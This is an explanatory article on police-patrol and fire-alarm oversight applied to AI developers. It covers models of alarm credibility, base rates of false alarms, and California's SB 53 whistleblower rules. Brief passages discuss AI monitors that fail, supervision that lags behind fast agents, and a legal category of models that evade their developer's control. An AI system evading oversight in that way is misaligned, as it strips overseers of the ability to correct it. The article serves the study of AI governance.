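# Fire-alarm and police-patrol oversight of AI developers

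## The two kinds of oversight and where the distinction comes from

Police-patrol oversight and fire-alarm oversight are two ways of supervising someone who knows more about their own conduct than the supervisor does. In police-patrol oversight, the supervisor searches for violations through inspections, audits or continuous monitoring. In fire-alarm oversight, the supervisor sets up channels for other people to report violations, and acts when they do. The political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz introduced the distinction in their 1984 article "Congressional Oversight Overlooked", which examines how the United States Congress controls federal agencies. Scholars have since applied it to courts and elections. It is also relevant to the newer problem of how governments can supervise the companies that build the most capable AI systems, which change faster than inspectors can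 follow.

### The 1984 argument

Congress writes statutes and leaves agencies to carry them out, and agency officials soon know far more about the work than any legislator. *Designing Bureaucratic Accountability* (Lupia and McCubbins, 1994) recounts Max Weber's argument that bureaucrats protect this advantage by keeping what they know secret. If he was right, a legislature that delegates has in effect abdicated. Congress did seem to have given up, since its members put little effort into routine reviews of agencies. Wikisum's *McCubbins and Schwartz*, a set of old student notes whose host does not vouch for them, lists the explanations that McCubbins and Schwartz's 1984 article set out to rebut: policy had grown too complex for Congress to supervise, members wanted to keep agencies out of politics, or Congress was too decentralised to build strong oversight bodies.

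McCubbins and Schwartz replied that Congress did oversee agencies, but preferred a kind of oversight that its critics were not counting. Cameron and Gordon (2021) summarise the mechanism in *Fire Alarms and Democratic Accountability*. Administrative procedures let private interests tell Congress when an agency departs from what Congress wanted, and relying on those interests is more efficient for Congress than patrolling because somebody else does the monitoring. The prospect of an alarm may also keep an agency in line before anyone complains.

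Cost is only half of the argument. The other half concerns which violations come to light. Suppose a statute tells an agency to award disability benefits fairly. A committee that patrols will pull a sample of files, most of them in order, and since "fairly" is vague it may not recognise a violation when it has one on the table. A claimant who writes to her representative brings a particular grievance against a particular office, and she votes. The alarm has picked out a violation that somebody cares about, and the legislator who fixes it can expect some credit. Patrols earn little of that. Brookings' *Congressional Oversight* (2016), from the Washington think tank, cites the political scientist Morris Fiorina for the point that routine oversight takes time and effort which voters do not reward, whereas fire-alarm oversight grabs headlines. (Brookings uses "fire alarm" more loosely than the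 1984 article did, for almost any reaction to something that has gone badly wrong, whether or not Congress had built a channel for hearing about it.)

Fire-alarm oversight works only if someone responds to the alarm. Hall and Miler (2008) observed that political scientists had studied the procedures of control at length but knew far less about when individual legislators choose to intervene. In their account, procedures may reduce the need for intervention but do not remove it.

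Not everyone accepts that the preference for alarms is healthy. Brookings' *A Congressional Oversight Office* treats Congress's retreat from routine, forward-looking patrols as a loss that risks handing power to the executive branch. Ban and Hill's *Efficacy of Congressional Oversight* notes that scholars still disagree about how much influence oversight of any kind gives Congress. The 1984 argument explains why legislators like alarms, but this does not establish that alarms protect the public. Alarms can suit legislators and still fail to protect the public when no one complains about a harm, whether because it is spread thinly across many people, because the victims cannot tell who caused it, or because it has not happened yet.

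### Principals, agents and sentinels

The terms "principal" and "agent" come from economics. A principal delegates a task or permits an activity, and wants it done in the principal's interest. The agent acts, and knows more about its own actions than the principal does. *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), which applies principal-agent theory to public offices that use AI, lists the theory's usual assumptions. These include that the agent's actions matter to the principal, that the principal cannot observe them directly and must infer performance from results, and that a single unified principal sets the terms.

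When this framework is applied to AI companies, the principal is a legislature or regulator and the agent is the developer. (The term "AI agent" has a separate meaning, an AI system that plans and carries out tasks with little human involvement.) The comparison with government agencies is imperfect. Congress created the agencies that McCubbins and Schwartz wrote about, and Lupia and McCubbins mention scholars who stress how much control this gives legislators, who can screen candidates for agency posts and set agencies' budgets and jurisdictions. Governments don't have these powers over a private company that started building language models on its own initiative. They permit the activity and want it done safely, and they have to rely more heavily on information and penalties. A developer may also have several principals at once, such as California, the US federal government and the European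 Union.

Cameron and Gordon use the word "sentinel" for anyone in a position to raise the alarm. For example, a judge who dissents on a three-judge appeals panel alerts the Supreme Court that her colleagues may have strayed from its doctrine, and a candidate who combs through an incumbent's voting record does something similar for voters. For an AI developer, the likely sentinels are its employees, its users, the victims of its systems and its rivals. Employees can see a model before anyone outside the company does. Users see how the product behaves. Victims know that something has happened to them, though not always what caused it, and rivals understand the technology but gain from a competitor's trouble. Sentinels with interests of their own may stay silent or raise false alarms, so a principal needs some reason to believe them.

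Lupia and McCubbins, one of whom had co-written the 1984 article, draw the line between the two kinds of oversight in a slightly unusual place. A legislator can learn what an agent is doing in one of three ways, they write, each with a serious drawback:

- by monitoring it directly, which eats up time and defeats much of the purpose of delegating to a specialist;
- by asking the agent, who has the information and may be reluctant to give it up;
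- by listening to an informed third party, who costs the legislator little but may misrepresent matters for private ends.

They call direct monitoring a police patrol and count both of the others as fire alarms. Under this definition, a developer's report of its own accident is also a fire alarm. Much AI law depends on such reports, so the broader definition is useful, as long as one remembers that a company has less reason than an outsider to report its accidents.

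Hardly anyone has explicitly applied the 1984 distinction to AI. Peterson (2026), in *AI Governance under Political Turnover*, cites it, but he writes about governments' own use of AI in administration. Drawing on the older literature, he says that standardised complaint procedures and routine documentation make it easier for outsiders to verify a violation. He warns that later officials can also learn from stable review criteria exactly what passes and what draws scrutiny. A developer facing the same test every year could presumably learn it in the same way, though this extends Peterson's argument. Sorting AI laws into patrols and alarms is also an interpretation that their drafters did not supply. The phrase "no fire alarm for AGI" (artificial general intelligence) uses the words in a different sense. It concerns whether any event will make the public recognise the danger from AI in time.

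### The AI system as a second agent

A developer is a principal as well as an agent, because the systems it builds also act. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2026) analyses AI agents using both the economic theory of principals and agents and the common law of agency, which governs people who act on another's behalf. In his hypothetical example, a user tells an AI agent to make $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months, starting from $100,000. The instruction leaves open which ways of making money are off limits, how often the system should report back or ask for consent, and whether it may pass work on to other agents. These are old problems of information asymmetry, discretionary authority and loyalty, usually addressed through incentives, monitoring and enforcement. Kolt doubts that these remedies will work well on systems whose decisions nobody can interpret and which operate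 at unprecedented speed and scale.

In Kolt's account, the principal is mainly the user. The developer is in much the same position, most obviously when it uses its own AI agents internally.

*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) finds that the formal apparatus of principal-agent theory, with its authorised actions, reporting and constraints, carries over cleanly to AI systems, but that the assumption underneath it does not. Economists suppose that an agent has interests of its own, which may conflict with the principal's. For an AI system, the paper replaces this assumption with misalignment and behavioural drift, meaning inherited or developed dispositions that diverge from what the principal set out. A human subordinate also absorbs much unstated guidance through training and conversation. For an AI system, someone has to make that guidance explicit beforehand, in a form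 the principal can inspect later.

Human oversight of AI agents also faces practical obstacles. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), meaningful oversight requires people to watch agents in real time and override them where necessary. This is hard when agents act at superhuman speed, and harder when many of them interact. Emergency off-switches and rollbacks may fail, and rollbacks cannot undo irreversible actions. Close supervision also reduces the autonomy that makes agents worth buying. One response is to have AI systems monitor other AI systems. The 2025 version of *Governing AI Agents* points out that these monitors are subject to the same risks as the systems they watch, and that a failure could do wide damage if people had come to trust them.

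The regulator watches the developer, and the developer watches its systems. The regulator's oversight depends on the developer's, because a developer can report only what it has noticed. If its monitoring missed something a system did, the developer will leave it out of even an honest incident report, and a conscientious employee who relies on the company's logs will miss it too, though an outside victim might still notice.

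### Who starts the inquiry, and when the rule bites

Discussions of oversight often conflate who starts an inquiry with when a rule takes effect. The overseer starts the inquiry in a patrol, and somebody else does in an alarm. An ex ante constraint, such as a required test, a safety framework or a licence, applies before harm occurs. Ex post enforcement imposes a consequence, such as a fine, damages or withdrawal from the market, after a violation or a harm. All four combinations exist or have been seriously proposed, although it is easy to assume that patrols prevent and alarms punish.

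| | Before harm (ex ante) | After harm (ex post) |
|---|---|---|
| Police patrol | Mandatory government evaluation of a model before its release (US proposal) | Federal Trade Commission investigation of an AI company, opened on the agency's own initiative and ending in a penalty |
| Fire alarm | Protection for employees who disclose potential catastrophic risks (California law) | Developers' reports of serious incidents (EU AI Act) |

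The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines the proposal in the first cell. The evaluator would be CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It could not block a release, and if it missed a deadline, the developer could go ahead anyway. This is still police-patrol oversight, because the government would look for problems without waiting for a complaint.

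California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in 2025, is below it in the table. OnLabor's *The Fight to Protect AI Whistleblowers* describes the law's protection for certain whistleblowers who disclose information about potential catastrophic risks. The word "potential" puts the law in the left-hand column. Most whistleblowing channels protect people who report a breach of the law. Asterisk's *AI policy must fail gracefully* points out that an engineer who sees a model show dangerous capabilities in testing, before release, may have no clearly protected way to report them, because no one has yet broken a rule.

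The Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer-protection and competition agency, belongs in the top right-hand cell when it opens a case itself, but a case prompted by a consumer complaint belongs one row down. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, complains that large firms can treat such agencies' penalties as little more than a routine expense. It contrasts these penalties with the Food and Drug Administration's power to keep a medicine off the market until the agency approves it. Both arrangements can be patrols, but they differ in timing and in how much the company stands to lose. The choice of timing depends mostly on considerations other than who starts the inquiry.

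In the last cell, the developer itself raises the alarm. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* argues that the duty to report incidents is valuable because it keeps regulators informed about models they could not otherwise examine, but that it has a drafting flaw. The duty depends on what counts as a "serious incident", and the act defines that term only for AI systems, which it distinguishes, somewhat artificially, from the models that developers train.

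### The capability gap

Everything in the table depends on the overseer being able to understand what it finds or hears. The capability gap is the difference between what a developer or its systems can do and what an inspector can understand, test or observe in time. The gap has three parts, and money or legislation that closes one may not narrow the others.

The most familiar problem is a lack of expertise. Hadfield and Clark (2023), in *Regulatory Markets*, argue that legislatures and regulators lack the specialised technical knowledge to turn public demands into legal requirements. Clark works at Anthropic, which such requirements would govern, but people outside the industry often make the same complaint. AIWI, a group that campaigns for AI whistleblowers, adds in its *AI Whistleblowing Law Best Practice Guide* (2026) that outsiders rarely understand these companies' culture any better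 than their technology.

Even expert inspectors can be too slow. In *Send Them In*, a commentary on American AI policy, Leicht attributes the trouble more to the pace of progress than to any single capability or incident. Under the proposed CAISI evaluation, a developer may release its model once the deadline passes, so the Institute for Security and Technology concludes that the requirement would bind only to the extent that the agency can keep up with every frontier release. In *A Blueprint for a Federal Framework*, OpenAI reports early signs that AI is speeding up its own development, and expects this to create challenges that existing institutions are not equipped to address. OpenAI has a stake in any federal framework, but it has no obvious reason to exaggerate how poorly its overseers are prepared.

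The remaining part is access to what happens inside the company. A regulator with excellent staff and plenty of time still cannot assess a model it does not know about or an internal test whose results it never sees. The Institute for Law & AI calls these unknown unknowns.

Lupia and McCubbins explain why the knowledge gap matters so much. A legislature that keeps its power to reward and punish loses control only when the agent has so much hidden knowledge that the legislature cannot tell beneficial actions from harmful ones. Delegation then amounts to abdication, however severe the legal penalties. A wide gap weakens police patrols because inspections are less likely to find violations that exist, and so deter less. Fire alarms partly avoid this problem because employees already have the expertise and access that a regulator lacks, but the regulator still has to understand what they report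 and decide whether to believe it.

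## When an alarm from a third party can be believed

A regulator that relies on fire alarms has to decide which of them to believe. Lupia and McCubbins modeled this decision as a game in which a legislature that knows little hears from someone who knows more and may be lying. They had Congress and federal agencies in mind, but little in the model depends on the agent being a government body.

### The model step by step

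Every policy in the model is a point on a line from 0 to 1, which could represent the strictness of a rule on factory emissions. An agency has proposed a new rule, at point *o*, to replace the status quo, at point *sq*. The principal has a favourite point *P* and the sentinel a favourite point *F*. Each loses in proportion to the outcome's distance from its favourite point, so an outcome *x* is worth −|*x* − *P*| to the principal and −|*x* − *F*| to the sentinel. The principal knows *sq* but not *o*, so unlike the sentinel, it cannot tell what the new rule would do. The principal may also be unsure what the sentinel wants.

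The game then runs as follows:

1. The sentinel tells the principal that the proposal is "better" or "worse" for the principal than the status quo. It is free to lie.
2. A verifier reveals the true location of the proposal with probability *v*, and otherwise adds nothing. If the verifier exposes a lie, the sentinel pays a penalty *t*.
3. The principal may pay to look at the proposal itself. This is the model's police patrol.
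4. The principal accepts the proposal or keeps the status quo.

A lying sentinel faces an expected penalty of *t* × *v*, so lying is worthwhile only if the sentinel gains more than that from changing the outcome. For example, if the penalty is 1 and the chance of exposure is 40%, a lie that would gain the sentinel 0.3 isn't worth telling. If anything, this threshold overstates the incentive to lie, because an exposed liar is penalized and gains nothing. When the verifier speaks up, the principal learns the truth and chooses correctly.

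### Four conditions for learning

Lupia and McCubbins find four conditions under which the principal can learn something from the sentinel's message or from the circumstances around it.

One condition that can make an alarm believable is a penalty for lying, though the principal learns fairly little from it. If a sentinel who faces a penalty says "better", the principal can rule out that the proposal is slightly worse, because nobody would risk the penalty for so small a gain. The proposal could still be much worse, because a sentinel with more to gain may lie despite the penalty. The strength of the deterrent is the product of the chance of catching a liar, the chance of punishing a liar who has been caught, and the size of the punishment. Lupia and McCubbins think the first is the hardest to secure. The penalty need not be large or certain, but there is no deterrent if any of the three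 is zero.

When an agency has to spend money and staff time to make a proposal, the principal can also infer that the proposal differs from the status quo by enough to justify the expense, but not whether the change would be good. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act, for instance, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had to design a testing requirement for a chemical before it could write a rule regulating that chemical. An agency that goes through both stages presumably expects the result to matter.

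Shared preferences make an alarm credible more directly, because a sentinel that wants what the principal wants has no reason to mislead it. The principal can then treat the message as true. If the principal is certain that they want opposite things, and the sentinel faces no penalty for lying, it should ignore the message. Most cases fall between these two, and the principal gives the message more weight the more likely it thinks it is that the sentinel shares its preferences.

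The verifier sometimes tells the principal the answer, and the sentinel is more truthful because it knows this might happen.

Except in a few extreme cases, none of these conditions is necessary or sufficient on its own. But if all four are absent, the principal learns nothing from the alarm, and if investigating for itself is also too burdensome, delegating amounts to abdicating. A good outcome then depends on the agency happening to want what the legislature wants.

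### A worked example

The article's appendix gives a numerical example. The status quo is 0.2. The legislature's favourite point is 0.5, so it would like a stricter emissions rule, while the agency's is 0.1, so it would like a laxer one. The legislature doesn't know the agency's preference, and thinks the proposal is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1.

Suppose first that the agency loses nothing by making a proposal and there is no sentinel. The agency proposes 0.1. The legislature expects a proposal to be 0.25 away from its favourite point on average, while the status quo is 0.3 away, so it accepts. The actual proposal is 0.4 away, which leaves the legislature worse off than if it had kept the status quo.

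Now suppose that making a proposal costs the agency 0.05. The legislature can infer that the proposal is not between 0.15 and 0.25, since so small a change would not be worth the cost. The expected distance falls slightly, to about 0.244. (Lupia and McCubbins print 0.238, which is the figure for a cost of 0.1.) This is still less than 0.3, so the legislature accepts and makes the same mistake. A cost of 0.1 or more would have prevented the mistake, because the agency would then gain nothing by proposing. But raising the cost that far amounts to not delegating at all, and it would also discourage agencies with modest but useful ideas.

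The next example adds a sentinel whose favourite point is also 0.1. It could be a trade association that has persuaded most people it is neutral. The legislature thinks there is an 80% chance that the sentinel shares its favourite point of 0.5 and a 20% chance that the sentinel's is 0.1. Even a sentinel at 0.1 agrees with the legislature about proposals above 0.8, which both dislike, so the legislature puts the overall chance of agreement at 84.4%. There is no penalty for lying. The agency proposes 0.1, the sentinel says "better", and the legislature believes it. Lupia and McCubbins's formula gives a 76% chance that the proposal is better, or nearer 94% if one counts only the messages that each type of sentinel would send. The legislature's belief is therefore reasonable, but the resulting policy is 0.4 away from its favourite point.

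Finally, if the expected penalty *t* × *v* rises from 0 to 0.1, it cancels the sentinel's gain from the lie, which is the distance between 0.2 and 0.1. The sentinel says "worse", the legislature rejects the proposal, and the status quo stands. The same penalty would not have stopped a lie with a larger gain. If a different agency had proposed 0.5, exactly what the legislature wants, this sentinel would have gained 0.3 by calling it "worse".

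Lupia and McCubbins leave direct monitoring out of the example, but its value is easy to calculate. In the first version, inspecting the proposal would let the legislature reject anything below 0.2 or above 0.8, for an average gain of 0.04. Once a sentinel it trusts has said "better", inspecting the proposal adds only about 0.01. A trusted alarm therefore weakens the case for a patrol, even when the trust is misplaced.

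### Where credible sentinels come from

In the example, the legislature thought that the sentinel was probably a friend. In *Bureaucratic Accountability for Regulatory Decisions*, a comment on Lupia and McCubbins's article, Bawn (1994) doubts that this is typical. The groups that raise alarms about regulation are those that gain or lose from it, such as polluters and the people who suffer from pollution. Legislators and agencies answer to many such groups at once, so their own preferences nearly always lie between those of the groups. Congress also knows what the Sierra Club and the National Coal Association each want from air quality standards. If Bawn is right, shared preferences will rarely make an alarm credible, and credibility will have to come mostly from penalties, costs and verification.

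Opposed sentinels can still be useful, because each can verify the other's claims. Lupia and McCubbins point out that a group which cares about its reputation will be careful about what it claims if a well-informed rival could expose a false claim. Lobbyists compete for a legislator's time, and one who has misled her may not get another chance. This check works best on issues that matter to many informed interests, and badly where only one side is organised. Congress has sometimes created its own verifiers. The General Accounting Office, which it set up in 1921 (now the Government Accountability Office), audits agencies and investigates them at the request of individual members.

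Whoever hears the alarm must also be able to check it easily. Cameron and Gordon reach this conclusion about elections, where a challenger has every reason to look for the incumbent's misconduct and publicise it. Voters can learn a lot from challengers, but only if they can check the accusation with almost no effort. Otherwise the incumbent can call it fake, and voters will often ignore it. The same should apply to a regulator that receives technical evidence it cannot check.

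### Mistakes that nobody complains about

Unlike Lupia and McCubbins's sentinel, who always says something, the sentinels in *The Limits of Bureaucratic Efficiency* (Prendergast 2003) stay silent about half of the mistakes. An official decides whether to grant a client a benefit, such as a medical procedure or a residence permit. The client knows whether he deserves it, but the official has only an imperfect impression, which improves if she makes an effort. Her superior can find out only through a costly investigation, and so waits for complaints.

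Clients complain when they are wrongly refused but not when they are wrongly approved. Cameron and Gordon compare them to students, who tell a professor when a teaching assistant gives them an unexpectedly low grade but never when the grade is unexpectedly high.

Suppose an official decides 100 applications, half of them deserving, and gets four out of five right in each group. She wrongly refuses 10 people and wrongly approves 10, but complaints can reveal only the wrongful refusals. If she approves everybody, she makes 50 mistakes and gets no complaints. Prendergast is most concerned that complaints give officials a reason to make the kind of error that complaints miss. He cites a press report from 2000 that tax investigations had dropped sharply after Congress stepped up its oversight of the Internal Revenue Service, because auditors were afraid of losing their jobs.

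An organisation that understands this will ignore some legitimate complaints, so that officials are less afraid to refuse people. It will investigate more of the cases in which nobody has complained, so that officials can't safely approve everyone. It will also take longer over decisions, because an official who is more certain she is right has less to fear from an investigation. Prendergast argues that these familiar irritations of bureaucracy can be the best available response to a bad situation. Investigating cases that nobody has complained about is police-patrol oversight, so in his model a fire alarm with biased sentinels also needs a patrol.

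The bias matters only when clients want something that the principal doesn't want them to have. *Consumers and Agency Problems* (Prendergast 2002) finds that feedback improves decisions when clients and the principal agree and can make them worse when they disagree. Both situations arise with AI systems. A user who gets a wrong answer from a chatbot wants it fixed, as the regulator does, but one who gets help with something the chatbot should have refused has no reason to tell anyone.

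Prendergast also shows that complaining has to be somewhat burdensome, but not too burdensome. If the burden is too great, nobody complains. If the burden is very small compared with what the client might gain, everyone who is refused complains, and a complaint no longer indicates that the official made a mistake.

### Honest alarms that lose their force

Even alarms that are always true can stop working. In *Whistleblowing and Compliance in the Judicial Hierarchy*, Beim, Hirsch and Kastellec model a lower court that decides a case, a potential whistleblower who may object, and a higher court that may step in. The whistleblower might be a dissenting judge on the same panel or an outside group that files a brief, and objecting may have a downside for her. The higher court sees the ruling and any objection, but it learns the facts of the case only if it reviews it. A review takes time, and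 the other players cannot predict how much the higher court will mind spending it. The whistleblower never sends a false alarm, because a review would reveal the truth and the ruling would stand.

Some of the benefit comes even when no one blows the whistle. The lower court complies in some cases where it otherwise wouldn't, because it expects that defiance would bring an objection and then a review. The threat never secures full compliance, since there are always cases where the lower court cares a great deal about the outcome and the higher court probably won't think a review worthwhile.

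Surprisingly, the lower court complies most when there is an intermediate amount of whistleblowing. The higher court treats a whistle as a sign that something fairly serious has happened. If the whistleblower also objects to minor departures, the average whistle indicates a less serious violation, so the higher court reviews fewer of the cases. The lower court then has less to fear, and beyond a certain point more frequent whistleblowing reduces its compliance. Whistleblowers who object most readily, either because they are ideologically far from the lower court or because they lose little by objecting, are the least effective at getting a case reviewed.

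Even a whistleblower who shares the higher court's preferences exactly blows the whistle too often, so she is not the best one for the court. She thinks about the case in front of her and ignores how one more whistle affects how much the court can learn from whistles in general. Lupia and McCubbins are right that a message from someone with the same preferences is credible, but a principal with limited time needs to know how bad a violation is as well as whether there was one.

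Cameron and Gordon compare this to the boy who cried wolf, though unlike in the fable, the violations are real but too small to be worth the court's attention. Making a reporting channel easier and safer to use brings in violations that would have stayed hidden, but it can also bury the serious reports among the trivial ones. Beim and colleagues note a parallel in Takáts's work on banks that must report suspicious transactions, where moderate fines for failing to report do more to curb money laundering than heavy ones.

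### How many alarms are real

The probability that an alarm is real depends on how common the problem is as well as on how careful the sentinels are. Most people have poor intuitions about this probability.

Suppose that 1% of 10,000 cases are dangerous. Sentinels report 80% of the dangerous cases and also, by mistake, 5% of the harmless ones. They therefore report 80 of the 100 dangerous cases and 495 of the 9,900 harmless ones. The share of alarms that are real is

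(0.01 × 0.80) / (0.01 × 0.80 + 0.99 × 0.05) = 0.008 / 0.0575 ≈ 14%.

So about six out of seven alarms are false, even though the sentinels correctly judge 95% of harmless cases. Reporting every dangerous case would raise the share of alarms that are real to only about 17%. Cutting mistaken reports from 5% to 1% of harmless cases would raise it to about 45%. If the danger is ten times rarer, at one case in 1,000, fewer than 2% of alarms are real. Catastrophic risks are presumably this rare, so a channel for reporting them will produce mostly false alarms even if its users are conscientious.

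The alarms are still useful. An overseer who investigates all 575 will find a dangerous case about once in every seven investigations, compared with about once in every 100 for one who picks cases at random. Whether one in seven is good enough depends on how much an investigation costs and how bad the danger is. The overseer would still need another method to find the 20 dangerous cases that nobody reported.

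Real alarm systems can do much worse than 14%. *Burglary reduction and improved police performance through private alarm response* (Blackstone, Hakim and Meehan, 2020) reports that 94–99% of police responses to burglar alarms are to false ones. In the United States these calls make up 10–20% of all calls to the police, and each usually takes two officers about 20 minutes. The police have responded much as the higher court does in Beim and colleagues' model, by giving burglar alarms low priority. Before Salt Lake City changed its policy, officers there took 40 minutes on average to arrive, and in Southern California they took about two and a half hours. In a study of Californian cities, 16,000 alarm responses led to eight arrests.

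Cities have tried fines, fines that rise with each offence, and criminal charges for repeat offenders, but the share of alarms that are false has stayed above 90%. Lupia and McCubbins's model suggests that penalties work when a sentinel is choosing whether to lie, but most false burglar alarms come from mistakes and faulty equipment. In one British study, insects set off 30% of alarms and pets set off 10%.

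Adding a verifier worked better. From December 2000, police in Salt Lake City responded to a burglar alarm only after someone, usually a private guard, had checked the premises in person or by camera. Blackstone and colleagues compared the city with a weighted combination of similar cities that had kept the old system. They associate the change with 87% fewer alarm calls to the police and 26% fewer burglaries. Salt Lake City was the only city with good enough records for this analysis. Among eight communities that introduced such a policy, false alarms fell over the first year or two by anywhere from 7% in Broomfield, Colorado, to 97% in Milwaukee.

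A regulator could not screen alarms about dangerous AI models nearly as easily as a guard can check a burglar alarm. The guard needs only a few minutes, but checking an alarm about a model might take weeks of testing by people with access to it.

### What happens after an alarm

In these models, the principal acts if it believes the alarm and the stakes are high enough to justify acting, but actual legislators have many other things to do. Hall and Miler's *What Happens After the Alarm?* examines how members of Congress reacted after the EPA proposed stricter limits on smog and soot in late 1996. Industry groups raised the alarm, warning of lost jobs and disputing the science. Health and environmental groups defended the proposal.

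Hall and Miler interviewed 15 of the main lobbyists, six in favour of the rule and nine against. They asked the lobbyists how often they had been in touch with each of the 51 members of the House Commerce Committee. They also counted the substantive points each member made for or against the rule in letters to the EPA and in five hearings.

Both sides mostly lobbied legislators who already agreed with them. Industry lobbyists contacted their allies more than three times as often as uncommitted legislators and nearly six times as often as opponents. This makes little sense if lobbying is meant to change minds. Hall and Miler explain it as a subsidy. A sympathetic legislator may want to intervene but lack the time and expertise, so lobbyists supply research, draft questions and explain the issue to her staff. One lobbyist described "panic calls" from congressional staff who needed questions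 just before a hearing.

The subsidy seems to have worked. Hall and Miler estimate that a typical ally of the environmental groups made about one point in favour of the rule if they never contacted her, and almost four if they contacted her 30 times. A typical ally of industry made 2.5 points against the rule with no contacts and about four with 30, and made 10 more with 80 contacts. But industry had about twice as many contacts overall. It contacted nine members 30 or more times, while the environmental groups contacted only one member more than 30 times. Campaign contributions had no detectable effect once Hall and Miler took lobbying into account.

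The study covers one unusually prominent dispute and relies on lobbyists' estimates of their own contacts, and Hall and Miler don't claim that the dispute is typical. The side that lobbied more also lost, since President Clinton approved the new standards in June 1997. Still, the study shows that a sentinel often has to help the overseer respond, and that some sentinels have the resources to help much more than others. An employee who reports a problem at an AI company has no lobbying staff to offer, while the company does. Legislators also have little to gain electorally from responding, because voters can rarely trace an improvement in an agency's policy to the member who pressed for it.

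### What an alarm presupposes about the harm

All of this assumes that someone can notice the harm or danger, trace it to whoever is responsible, and raise the alarm while there is still time to act.

Lupia and McCubbins assume in their main model that the sentinel knows what the proposal will do. In the variant that Bawn discusses, an organised group already knows this, but an unorganised one has to spend resources to find out. People who each suffer a small part of a large harm are usually unorganised, and each of them may have too little at stake to investigate.

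Tracing matters because overseers often listen only to people who can connect a harm to themselves. To challenge a regulatory decision in an American federal court, a person must generally show damage to her own interests, not just concern for the general welfare. Lupia and McCubbins give the example of *Allen v. Wright* (1984), in which parents of black schoolchildren wanted to sue the tax authorities for giving tax exemptions to private schools that discriminated by race. They could not sue unless their own children had been denied equal treatment. Congress has relaxed such requirements in some environmental laws, which let citizens sue over general environmental quality or the interests of an endangered species.

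Timing isn't a problem in Lupia and McCubbins's model, because the sentinel speaks before the principal decides and the principal can always keep the status quo. Nor is it a problem for a higher court, which can reverse a bad ruling after it is made. But when police take 40 minutes to answer a burglar alarm, the burglar is likely to be gone. Private guards typically arrive in 6–15 minutes and have a better chance of finding him. When a harm is irreversible, someone has to raise the alarm before it happens. At that stage there are no victims to complain, so the only possible sentinels are people who can see the danger developing.

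## Who can raise the alarm about an AI developer

### Employees

People who work at an AI company are the most likely to notice a danger inside it in time to act. They can see what a model does in testing, which safeguards the company has skipped, and whether its public statements are true. If they report a problem, they may lose their jobs, future work in a small industry, and the value of any shares they hold.

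In June 2024, a group of current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They argued that ordinary whistleblower protections were insufficient because many of the risks they worried about were not yet regulated. They asked companies to set up anonymous reporting channels and to stop enforcing agreements that barred staff from criticising their employers over those risks.

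California addressed part of this complaint in the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53). An older state law already protected any employee who reports what they reasonably believe to be a violation of the law. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that the new act makes the older protection more useful by creating duties that a developer can violate. Any employee can now report, with legal protection, that a developer has concealed a serious incident, made misleading claims about catastrophic risk, or ignored its own published safety framework.

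Protection for reporting dangers that break no law is much narrower. Under the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), it extends only to "covered employees", who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A covered employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety, and the danger has to result from a "catastrophic risk". This is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things:

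- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The Institute for Law & AI notes that the definition would exclude a risk of 49 deaths and might exclude a risk of hundreds of deaths in separate incidents. It also excludes cyberattacks directed by a human, however large. By comparison, New York's general whistleblower law covers significant harm to even one person. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that legislators dropped whistleblower protections from the state's frontier AI law, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. AI staff in New York therefore have to rely on the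 general law.

The term "covered employee" is also unclear. On a broad reading, it includes anyone who works on information security, since stolen model weights (the numerical parameters that determine how a model responds) can lead to a critical safety incident. On a narrow reading, it includes only the part of the safety team that handles catastrophic risks. A court may eventually decide, but until then an employee has to guess whether she is covered before she speaks. Neither reading covers contractors, although developers often hire them to test models for dangerous behaviour.

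The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would cover more people and more dangers. As introduced, it would protect contractors as well as employees and would cover reports that a company had failed to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger, even if nobody had broken a law.

#### What happens to an employee's report

A covered employee in California can report a concern about a danger to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the authority to investigate or correct the problem. She has no explicit protection if she goes to the press, even when the danger is imminent. Large developers (those with annual revenue above $500 million) must also provide an anonymous internal channel. They must send monthly updates to the person who made a report, and share reports and responses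 every quarter with directors and officers, except those the report accuses.

If the company retaliates, the employee can sue. Once she shows that her report probably contributed to her treatment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have treated her the same way without the report. She can also ask for an injunction, and if she wins, the court can make the company pay her legal fees. These remedies matter more than the government's fine for retaliation, which is at most $10,000, or 0.002% of revenue for a company just big enough to count as large.

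The anonymous channel may not protect everyone who uses it. The Institute for Law & AI observes that the act doesn't forbid a company from trying to identify an anonymous whistleblower, and that this is easier when only a few people may use the channel. An employee may use the channel if she believes her report in good faith, but she is protected from retaliation only if she has reasonable cause to believe it. If the company identifies and retaliates against an employee who was sincere but had weak evidence, she may have no claim under the act.

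It is even less clear what the government must do with a report. The attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene when a company has broken no law, and no federal authority has established jurisdiction over these risks. Beginning in 2027, SB 53 does require the attorney general to publish an annual summary of employees' reports, without identifying details. A warning could therefore reach the right office and lead to no action beyond being included in that summary.

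Speaking up is risky for an employee, so trivial complaints are less likely, which in Beim and colleagues' model is a reason to take her seriously. But SB 53 sets no penalty for a false report, though it doesn't protect one made without reasonable cause. She may want to prevent a disaster and also resent her manager or own shares in the company. She can often point to test results or internal messages, but the attorney general needs expert staff to interpret them.

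### The developer reporting on itself

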